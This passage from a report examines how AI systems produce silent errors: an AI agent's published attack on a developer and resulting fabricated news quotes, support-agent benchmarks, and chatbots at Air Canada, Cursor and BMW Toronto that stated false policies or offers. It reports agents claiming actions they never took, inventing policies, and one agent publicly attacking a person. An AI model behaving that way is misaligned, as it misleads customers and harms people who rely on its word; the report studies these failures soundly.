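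The victim did most of the correcting himself, spending hours that same day writing his own account. The agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the operator kept the agent running for another six days. The Decoder quotes the operator's apology, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

### False quotations in the news report

On Friday 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog, but he had never written them. One was a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

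In this case a reporter had used a chatbot. Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, co-wrote the article and explained the error in a statement, which Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards said he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool that was supposed to extract exact quotations. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI programs, which may be why the first tool failed. He guessed that ChatGPT couldn't open the page either and made the sentences up.

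Edwards insisted that humans had written the text of the article. That is probably true, but the false quotations came from his research notes. Buscaglia's invented books got into the supplement in much the same way. Ars Technica had a written rule against publishing unlabelled AI material, and King Features had its own policy. Such rules can't prevent errors the writer doesn't know about unless somebody also compares the text with its sources. Searching Shambaugh's blog post for the quotations would have taken a minute.

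Careful reading alone would probably not have caught the invented quotations. The article also falsely quoted Shambaugh as saying that inaccurate content can "become part of a persistent public record". He does worry about this, and used almost the same phrase when he complained about the article. An editor who knew his views would have had no reason to question the quotation.

Edwards, his co-author Kyle Orland, or an editor could have made the comparison. Edwards said that Orland had no role in the error, and Orland said that he had followed the site's rule to the best of his knowledge, which suggests that he accepted his colleague's quotations without checking them. Nobody from the site had contacted Shambaugh, who found the quotations when he read the published article.

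Ars Technica took the article down the same day, according to 404 Media, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later. In a note published on the Sunday, the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh. Fisher said a review of recent work had found no further problems. By the end of the month the site had dismissed Edwards.

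Shambaugh sees this as an example of accountability working. Readers knew which publication to blame, more than 1,300 of them commented on the site's statement, and the people responsible admitted the mistake. The agent, by contrast, had no reputation to lose, and for days nobody knew who was running it. The comparison is fair, but accountability at Ars Technica began only after publication, and it began quickly because the man the site had misquoted was following the coverage closely.

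### Errors that gain credibility as they travel

The errors in these texts were found by a book blogger, a legal scholar and the victim of the misquotation, not by the people who should have checked them. Each of the three happened to know something that made a false statement stand out. Errors that no such reader sees will tend to survive longer. The professor of leisure studies had no readers or colleagues who might have wondered about her, and her name came up only after reporters had started going through the supplement.

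The book list also became more believable as it moved toward publication. A title in a chatbot's answer is only a suggestion, but by the time the list reached Chicago, it had passed through a professional writer and a Hearst company and was appearing under a newspaper's name. The Sun-Times later admitted that it hadn't told readers the section came from outside. A reader who assumes that the writer, the distributor and the newspaper each catch 80% of the false titles that reach them would expect only one in 125 to get into print (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each leaves the checking to the others, all of them get through. A person who saw the list in both newspapers might even have taken the second as confirmation of the first, although both had bought the same pages.

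News sites depend on each other in the same way. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* explains that its writer often cites Ars Technica because he respects his readers, "and I assume it does the same". This is a sensible way to choose sources, but it also makes a false quotation from a careful publication more likely to be repeated than one from an obscure blog, and gives the next writer less reason to check it.

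The agent's post persuaded people even though no respected name was behind it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion. This is his own impression of comments about himself, so the exact share isn't reliable. But the pattern is plausible, because few people will read a long technical discussion to check whether a blog post left something out.

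Corrections don't spread as widely as the errors they correct. Ars Technica removed its whole article, including the parts that were true. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong, because people could take the retraction to mean that the agent's attack had never happened, and he says some already had.

Other versions of the story were appearing by then. Atoms' *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026), a web page dated 14 February, attributes the attack to Shambaugh's own assistant, an AI agent named "Sham" with access to his e-mail and calendar, which supposedly published it on his own blog. None of this matches what happened. The page's counter showed zero readers, so it may have misled nobody so far. But Shambaugh was concerned about what another AI agent would find if a future employer asked it to look him up, and that agent might find the page even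 if nobody has read it.

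## Tests of whether support agents follow company policy

Customer support is easier to test than journalism because the company's rules usually determine what the agent should do. One demanding public test gives an agent the work of a bank's support desk, and the best models complete about half of the tasks correctly. In early December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard for this test, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The published test has 97 tasks, so the gap between first and third place is less than one task, which is weak evidence of which model is better.

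Sierra, which sells AI support agents, published the test in March 2026, when the best model passed 25.5% of the tasks. The score has roughly doubled in nine months, though the two figures come from different testers and perhaps different set-ups.

### A scripted customer and a database

The banking test belongs to a family of tests that began in 2024 with τ-bench (the Greek letter tau stands for tool, agent and user). In each task, a language model plays the customer, following a script about what the customer wants and how to react. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database of accounts or orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, and the agent fails the task if the two differ. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* contrasts this final-state grading with grading how polished or convincing the conversation sounds.

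The travel firm's £180 refund would fail such a test despite the friendly e-mail, because the database would show £180 where the terms allow £90. Final-state grading is good at catching this kind of silent error, as long as someone has worked out the correct result in advance.

In the older airline and retail tasks, the agent starts with most of the rules and tools in front of it. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads the rules of an invented bank over 698 documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. Fifty-one of the tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the page mentioning a tool can't use it.

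### A dispute and a higher credit limit

Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a task in which a customer wants to dispute a card transaction and get a higher credit limit. The agent must first verify the customer's identity by getting two correct details from among date of birth, e-mail, phone number and address, as the bank's policy requires. It must then find the rules for disputes and credit limits among the 698 documents.

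Neither request is especially hard by itself, but the bank automatically rejects a limit increase while a dispute is pending. The agent has to notice this and, according to Shi and colleagues, get the dispute resolved before it requests the higher limit. Many agents instead handle the requests in the order the customer gave them.

The agent also has to find the tools for these steps in the documents, unlock them and call them with the right details. Later in the conversation, the customer makes a claim that contradicts the bank's policy, and the agent has to reject it. A mistake at any of these points leaves the database in the wrong state.

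In another task, the agent has opened a dispute, and the system has replied that the dispute is still under review. The customer then says that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents grant the request instead of refusing it, without checking the customer's claim against the system's reply, which is already in the conversation.

The order of actions matters even more in a task with four requests. A customer, Jordan Chen, wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account on record. Closing the current account early would also leave Chen with only a 12-day-old account, and customers need an account at least 14 days old to open a new savings account. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts, move the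 money and then close the old ones. It also has to explain the reason to Chen, who objects that closing accounts first is "the logical order".

Failures like these aren't the most frequent. When Shi and colleagues had language models sort the unsuccessful runs, about 5% involved the wrong order and about 4% involved too much trust in the customer. Poor searching and unwarranted assumptions accounted for about 23%. For instance, when a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, the agent assumes the question is about credit cards.

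Some failures would matter little to a real bank. In a task about closing a credit card, the agent must record the customer's reason, and forgetting to do so fails the task just as closing the wrong account would. The agent's instructions also discourage escalation. If the agent can handle a problem, the customer normally has to ask for a person four times before the agent may hand over the case. An agent that recognised a difficult case and passed it to a colleague would usually get no credit, although many firms would want an agent to do this when nobody reviews its work.

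### Passing once and passing four times

A support desk gets similar requests every day, so a firm needs to know whether an agent that handled one correctly will do so again. pass^k, the probability of success in all of k separate attempts, measures this. If the agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k from all n. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

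If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, its pass^1 is 75%. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so its pass^2 is 50%. Its pass^4 is zero because one attempt failed.

The best model in March, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the banking tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. Its successes must cluster on certain tasks, because with the same 25.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have passed only about 0.4% of them four times in a row (0.255 to the fourth power).

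The published scores show how results cluster by task. GPT-5.2 scored 25.52% for passing one attempt, 16.84% for passing both of two, 11.86% for all of three and 9.28% for all of four. With four attempts at each of the 97 tasks, these scores fit only one set of whole-number counts for tasks passed zero, one, two, three or four times. The table compares those counts with the counts expected if every task had the same chance of being passed.

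| Successes in four attempts | Tasks, worked out from the scores | Tasks expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 | 5 | 41 |
| 0 | 59 | 30 |

GPT-5.2 failed 59 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts, about twice as many as would be expected if every task were equally likely to fail. Repeated failures are easier to find than random ones, so a firm using the agent can have a person handle those kinds of request. This would not prevent every failure, because GPT-5.2 also failed 53 of its 152 attempts at the other 38 tasks.

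A single successful trial is also weak evidence that an agent handles a task reliably. Of GPT-5.2's 99 successful runs, 63 were on tasks that it failed in at least one other run. If a firm tried each kind of request once and then let the agent handle those that had worked, most of them would be requests that the agent sometimes gets wrong.

The number of attempts can change which set-up looks best. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt when it searched the documents through a command line. With a search tool that finds passages of similar meaning, the share it passed on a single attempt was slightly lower (24.7%), but the share it passed on all four of four attempts was higher (13.4%). The second set-up is probably better for a bank that answers the same question hundreds of times.

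Each attempt starts from a fresh database, unlike the later edits in DELEGATE-52, so pass^k measures consistency but not error propagation.

### Finding the rule and applying it

Better search alone would not have fixed the March results. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the models still failed most tasks because they misapplied the rules or missed how one rule affected another. The best score rose only to 39.7%, by Claude 4.5 Opus, which passed 26.8% of tasks on all four attempts. Giving some models all 698 documents at once produced much lower scores, with a best result of about 12%.

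The 40% limit applied only to the models of early 2026. In the months after the release, Sierra tested 11 newer model variants and let each choose among several search methods. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 37.4% for success on a single attempt and 20.6% for success on all four attempts. The leading models as of December score above 50% on the banking test.

Sierra attributes part of the progress to better searching. GPT-5.5 made fewer searches per task than GPT-5.2 (9.1 compared with 19.4), but they were more precise. The strongest agents searched again when the customer brought up something new, and they were better at stopping once the request was complete. Weaker agents often went on to do something the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to handling a replacement card. Final-state grading catches these extra actions because they change the database.

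Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of AI tests, lists these tasks as saturated. A travel firm's work with two pages of refund terms is probably closer to these older tasks than to the banking ones, as long as the firm deletes last year's terms. The banking scores are more relevant to a firm with hundreds of internal documents.

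### Phone calls

Agents do much worse in spoken conversations than in writing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks from the three older domains. GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in writing when it could reason at length before answering. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI solved 31 to 51% with clear sound, and 26 to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

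Many of the failures began with the identity check. For example, if the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code that a caller spells out, it can't open the booking. In a text chat, the customer would have typed the code. Voice agents also have to answer quickly, which leaves them less time to reason. Sierra reports that text models score only about 54% when they answer without extended reasoning.

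Victor Barres, one of the test's creators, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with those faster text models in about eight months. In July, xAI reported a score of 56.5% for its own product, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, according to Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0* (2026), a post on a shop's blog. That is still well below what a text agent can score when it has time to reason.

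### What a correct database leaves out

An agent can leave the database correct and still tell the customer something false. If the travel firm's agent paid the customer the correct £90 but also told her she could cancel free of charge next time, it would pass the test, because the database doesn't contain the promise.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) of Amadeus, a travel technology company, measured how often such things happen. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks and had GPT-5 read the conversations. A run passed their stricter test only if the database was right and the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

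Between 27% and 78% of the runs that had passed the original test broke at least one of these conditions. On the retail tasks, the stricter grading lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58%, and its rate of succeeding in all four attempts from 58% to 24%. Mistral Large 3 fell from 68% to 16%, which moved it from ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking to behind it. Mistral's errors included invented flight details and miscalculated refunds, while GPT-5 sometimes agreed to do something but never made the tool call.

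The researchers read all 131 suspect airline runs and agreed with the LLM judge in about 94 to 95% of them. This shows the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. Under the six conditions, a trivial slip also counts as much as a false statement about someone's rights, so the figures don't measure how much harm the agents would have done.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result on τ²-bench, a later version of the test. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one breach of procedure. The severity of the breaches matters even more here, because the most common one in Claude's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but most customers would never notice it. Skipping a required confirmation before a change is more serious.

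A practical approach for a firm without routine review is to grade the outcome and the conversation separately. *CXBench* (2026), a test for customer service in regulated industries, does this and also checks whether the agent made the required disclosures and avoided misleading promises.

The database also doesn't record waiting time. With the command-line search, GPT-5.2 took an average of 26 minutes per banking task and typically about three minutes for each reply. Claude 4.5 Opus took about three minutes for a whole task and passed almost as many tasks. Part of this difference depends on the speed of each provider's servers, but the delay affects customers whatever its cause. Final-state grading gives the two agents similar scores, even though a real customer might well have closed the chat before GPT-5.2 finished.

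### Customers played by a language model

The simulated customer waits because its script gives it no reason to leave. Shi and colleagues had experts check 194 of the conversations, and in only four did the simulated customer make an error that could have made the task impossible. This suggests that the simulated customers mostly followed their scripts, but it doesn't establish that they behaved like people.

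In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated 165 airline and retail tasks with 451 people playing the customer, and also with 31 language models in that role. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

People are harder to help than simulated customers because they say less. A typical person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer tends to give the full name, e-mail address, order number and date at once. About 29% of the messages from people were very short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing the customer. GPT-4o was also polite three times as often as people were. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers more often politely tried another approach.

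The participants also rated the conversations, and their ratings often disagreed with the database check. They considered a third of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful, and they judged 70.6% of the failed runs successful. The participants were playing customers, and a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids has every reason to call the conversation a success, so the disagreement does not show that the database check is wrong most of the time. But some tasks have more than one acceptable solution, and the check may accept only one of them.

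An LLM judge doesn't replace these human ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. This gap casts some doubt on the perfect marks for tone that GPT-5 gave all three models in the Amadeus study.

An agent's test score also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that changing the customer model shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulated customers represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well, so a firm with many such customers could see good test scores and still serve them badly. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated customers,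 then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, which seems a sensible use of a limited budget.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

Customers phrase the same request in many ways, and booking systems sometimes time out. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested how agents handle both problems on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, support and online shopping, again judging success by the final state. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.9% of the runs with the original wording. When Gupta rephrased the requests, added irrelevant details and had the customer correct something midway, the agents passed 88.1%.

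Gupta then deliberately made tools fail, using timeouts, refusals for too many requests, and incomplete answers. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults. A more elaborate agent that reviews its failures before trying again recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better, but with so few faults the difference could easily be due to chance.

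The evidence is also thin because Gupta ran each task only twice in each condition and the models are now old. The experiment is still useful for showing what to test. Unlike a timeout, an incomplete answer may give the agent no sign that something has gone wrong. An agent that receives only half of a customer's bookings could wrongly tell her that she has no trip on Saturday.

### Wrong answer keys and Sierra's interest

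A database check is reliable only if its answer key is correct, and some of the early keys were wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard for the original airline tasks, keeps only 26 of the 50. Some of the dropped tasks had unclear instructions or wrong passenger details. Some keys required the agent to cancel flights against policy, so an agent that followed the policy lost the point. The best agent scores 83.1% on the remaining 26.

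Sierra has since corrected many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, partly with the help of an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic. For the banking test, two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one and worked through at least one correct solution to it. Scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable, and a small improvement on the older tasks may come from corrections to the answer key rather than from the agent.

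Sierra also has a commercial interest in the results. A test that ordinary models often fail supports the idea that companies need a specialist to build their support agents, and both of Sierra's announcements end by inviting readers to find out what the company can do for them. This is a reason to be cautious about Sierra's explanations, but much less so about the scores, because the tasks are public, outsiders have found and corrected errors in them, and Artificial Analysis runs the banking test itself. However, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard ranks language models, so a firm choosing between Sierra and a competitor can't use it to compare how well each company's finished agent would follow the firm's own policy.

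## Support bots that invented a policy at Air Canada and Cursor

Checking the database can't detect a false promise, and the company often learns of one only when a customer tries to rely on it. In November 2022 a passenger bought two tickets after Air Canada's website chatbot described a refund that the airline didn't offer. Air Canada refused to pay the refund and lost before a tribunal fifteen months after the chat. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, an AI programming tool, told a user about a device limit that didn't exist. Cursor corrected the bot within hours of the complaint but still lost customers.

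### A refund after the flight

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

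The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, which gave the opposite rule, that requests made after the trip did not qualify for a reduced fare. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee estimated the bereavement fare at about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for it.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the outbound flight and C$845.38 for the return, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The airline refused, and still didn't pay after Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat in February 2023. In reply, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

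The evidence doesn't establish that a language model made the rule up, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The answer may have been fixed text that somebody wrote wrongly or forgot to update. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy "fabricated", which goes further than the tribunal did.

### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal theory. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that can arise when a seller doesn't take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. To rule for Moffatt, Rivers had to find all five elements of that wrong more likely than not.

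1. A duty of care: Air Canada owed one to Moffatt because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. An untrue or misleading statement: the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own web page, and the airline's representative had already conceded that it was misleading.
3. Negligence: Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the right answer was on another page, but didn't explain why customers should trust that page more or check one part of the site against another.
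4. Reasonable reliance: Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. Loss: Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if the full fare had been the only option.

Rivers found Air Canada negligent without discussing how it had tested or supervised its chatbot, so a deployer can't learn from the decision how much checking would have been enough. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) lists the level of oversight and the frequency of testing among the questions still unsettled in England too.

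Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal person, and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often present his description as the airline's own claim. He said that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline's argument would also have covered the employee who answered Moffatt's phone call, and Air Canada gave no reason for such a broad exemption.

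Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare for the same flights, including taxes and charges.

The damages are slightly wrong. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, but the decision gives the total as C$1,630.36 and also overstates the reduced price of the outbound flight by C$10. Without these errors, the damages would have been C$670.88. Rivers wrongly changed a subtraction that Moffatt had done correctly. People make silent errors too, here in a decision that lawyers have been citing for nearly three years.

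### How much weight one small claim can bear

Steve Hedley, a law scholar, thought the decision would be the first of many, but in an e-mail to other lawyers he called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal's job is to settle small disputes quickly and informally. Rivers decided the case from documents, without an oral hearing, and an employee represented Air Canada.

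The airline also argued its best defence poorly. It said its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, excluded liability, but it never submitted the relevant terms, so Rivers found the defence unproven. On the same mailing list, Kelvin Low asked what those terms were and whether they would be enforceable against a consumer. The case leaves both questions open, and a company that submits its contract as evidence might do better.

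No court elsewhere has to follow the decision, and Business Law Today, an American Bar Association magazine, points out that the tribunal isn't a court. In South Africa, according to the lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, no reported case has yet tested the same principles on a chatbot. They think courts there might well reason as Rivers did, and Legal 500 expects English courts to do so too. This seems likely, because almost none of the reasoning depends on AI. A post on the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's website, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on companies' responsibility for their pre-programmed tools.

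### The one-device rule

Cursor's users are mostly programmers, and many work on more than one computer. In April 2025 some of them found that the software logged them out whenever they changed machines. One, who used the name BrokenToasterOven on Reddit, asked customer support why. A support bot called "Sam" replied by e-mail that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*). The e-mail called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*), but no such policy existed.

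The user posted the answer on Reddit, and the story also spread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Readers believed the answer and were furious. BrokenToasterOven cancelled, and one reader wrote that he ran ten machines at once, didn't want ten subscriptions and was cancelling that day.

Cursor took about three hours to reply on Reddit that users were free to work on several machines. Michael Truell, a co-founder, blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He said the company had changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether the change was causing the logouts. On Hacker News, he added that Cursor had refunded the user and now labelled AI-written replies to support e-mails. The company continued to use AI for first replies.

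The label was a reasonable response to one complaint. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, had criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot. But customers can't tell from a label whether the rule in the e-mail exists. Moffatt never claimed to have mistaken Air Canada's chatbot for an employee, but the chatbot was still misleading. A link to the published rule is more useful, as long as the customer opens it, though the one Air Canada's chatbot supplied didn't help Moffatt.

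Cursor doesn't seem to have given up on automated support after the episode. Truell said in December 2025 that an AI help desk was handling 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). An internal help desk is safer than a customer-facing one, since an employee who gets an odd answer can ask a colleague.

### An offer from "Quinn"

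A car dealership in Toronto had a similar problem with a price in 2026. Zach Giacomelli's 2021 BMW X3 needed expensive repairs, and he asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy the car back. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, describes how the dealership's chatbot, Quinn, asked him about the car by text message and then offered C$27,162.79, exactly the amount he still owed on it. A salesperson soon phoned to tell him that Quinn was a chatbot and had made a mistake, and that the dealership would pay at most C$20,000.

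The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, traced the error to an employee's miscommunication, which led the chatbot, Quinn, to treat Giacomelli's debt as the dealership's offer. Quinn was only supposed to pass on offers that people had made, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. The wrong figure came from a member of staff rather than the bot, so a rule against independent negotiation did not stop it.

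It is uncertain whether Giacomelli had a contract. He had made a counteroffer of C$28,500, and in ordinary contract law a counteroffer usually ends the original offer. But Quinn had replied that the figure seemed reasonable and proposed a meeting to "lock it in today at 3:30". A lawyer consulted by Canada's CBC News thought it was reasonable to believe a deal was in place.

The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News called, so no court had to decide, and "forced" in Edelstein's headline refers at most to pressure from publicity. The dealership also said that only employees would present offers from then on. *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), an editorial in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, likewise says that a bot may answer routine questions and book appointments with little oversight, but a person should approve any binding offer to buy.

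### How the errors came to light

None of the three companies found its error by reviewing a sample of its bot's messages, as far as the published accounts show. The table compares what happened instead.

| | Air Canada | Cursor | BMW Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exposed the error | A customer claimed the refund and staff refused it | A user posted the reply on a forum | A salesperson saw the offer before the sale |
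| Time until the company admitted it | 89 days after the chat | About three hours after the forum post | Soon after the offer |
| Known cost | C$812.02 | One refund and an unknown number of cancellations | About C$7,000 above its own valuation |

Air Canada's error probably lasted the longest. Anyone who asked about bereavement fares before the airline changed the chatbot might have received the same answer, and the tribunal's decision contains no figure for how many did. Some may have claimed a refund and given up when the airline refused. Pursuing C$650 took Moffatt months of e-mails with the airline and then a tribunal case.

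Thousands of potential customers learned of one Cursor support e-mail because its recipient made it public. The publicity multiplied the damage, but it also brought a co-founder into the discussion the same day. If the user had accepted the invented rule and bought a second subscription, Cursor's revenue would have gone up, and the bot could have kept giving the same explanation for weeks.

How much each company lost had little to do with the size of the original mistake. Refusing Moffatt's claim added only C$161.14 in interest and fees to Air Canada's bill, but it also took staff time and made the airline the standard example of a company with an unreliable chatbot. Cursor owed nobody a large refund and probably lost more in cancelled subscriptions, though no figure is public. PYMNTS reports that insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering claims over faulty AI products in May 2025. Such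 a policy pays when a customer sues, so it would not help a company whose customers just leave.

### Why customers believed the answers

A customer who doubts a company's refund rule has to ask the same company that stated it, whereas a reader who doubts a book recommendation can look up the title in a library catalogue. Moffatt contacted Air Canada a second time, by phone on the day of the booking, and still believed the false rule afterwards. Asking again by e-mail may only bring another automated reply. Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer with a different problem, told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned and probably AI-generated response several times.

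The false answers also fitted what the customers could see. Cursor was logging people out when they changed machines, and a one-device rule explained this better than an apology for an unknown fault would have. Software companies often limit devices, airlines give refunds after travel for some reasons, and 90 days is a plausible deadline. Giacomelli's offer matched his debt to the cent, which may have suggested to him that the dealership had looked up his account.

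Employees are better placed to notice such mistakes because they know the actual rule. The salesperson at BMW Toronto needed only to see the figure to spot the mistake. At Air Canada, whoever handled the refund claim knew that the airline didn't pay such claims after travel, but Moffatt had already flown by then.

### "The bot had no authority"

A company may argue that its bot had no authority to change the terms or make a commitment. This can be a serious defence when the bot has made a promise, because a contract needs the company's agreement, and nobody at BMW Toronto had agreed to pay C$27,162.79. But the company may still be bound through apparent authority if its own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe that the bot could act for it. A dealership that lets a bot name a price and arrange the closing meeting does much to create that belief.

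The defence succeeded in China in January 2026, in a case described in Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*. A general chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted the address was right, and promised 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. It also suggested that the user sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, but the court dismissed the claim because an AI system can't act as its provider's agent and the promise didn't express the provider's intention. Providers must clearly warn users that answers may be wrong and take reasonable steps to make them accurate, but they don't have to guarantee accuracy.

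That reasoning couldn't have helped Air Canada much. Its chatbot was speaking for the airline about the airline's own fares, whereas the Hangzhou chatbot was answering a question about somebody else's campus. Moffatt also had to show only that Air Canada had carelessly given false information that led to a loss, not that the chatbot had changed the fare rules. The damages were meant to bring the price down to the bereavement fare, so he received nearly as much as he would have if the promise had been binding.

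Suppose the travel firm's agent tells a customer that she can cancel her next trip for free. Because of this, she books a £400 holiday, then cancels and gets only half her money back. Even if the firm proves that its agent had no power to change the terms, she may still have a claim for the other £200. Consumer law gives her a further argument in many countries. Durman and colleagues note that South Africa's Consumer Protection Act, for example, prohibits misleading representations to consumers. A statement can mislead a customer even if the agent had no authority to make it.

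Much then depends on whether it was reasonable for the customer to rely on the bot's answer. A legal analysis published on Mondaq in October 2026 compares a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page with one inside a customer's account that addresses her by name and states her payment deadline. She has far more reason to trust the deadline. A general warning about errors matters, but less if the company also gives the bot access to her account, lets it answer without caveats and makes a human hard to reach.

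Customers who manipulate a bot are in a weaker position. In February 2026 an anonymous British shop owner claimed on Reddit that a customer had talked a chatbot into a 25% discount, then into one of 80%, and placed an order worth more than £8,000. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* repeats the story, which nobody seems to have verified. If it is true, the customer would struggle to argue that he believed the shop meant to sell at that price.

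A bot can also create liability without saying anything false. The Mondaq analysis gives the example of a bank customer who writes "That transfer was not mine". Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a valid notice of an error, even an oral one, starts an investigation procedure that the bank must follow. The bank may ask for written confirmation within ten business days, but the procedure has already begun. If the chatbot replies with sympathy and accurate general advice but never passes the message on, the bank could miss its legal duties. Whether a chat message counts as notice depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers.

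Credit-card billing errors come under a stricter rule, Regulation Z. The customer generally has to write to a designated address within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error, so a chat message may not count. But if the chatbot answers that it has opened a dispute, she has no reason to send the letter, and the deadline may pass. If it does, the bank's argument that the chatbot lacked authority doesn't apply, because she has lost a right she already had and isn't asking the bank to honour a new promise.

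Getting such messages to a person quickly would prevent some of these losses. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This won't help a customer who wrongly believes that her dispute is already open, because she won't know to ask for a person.

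## How a company decides what counts as good output

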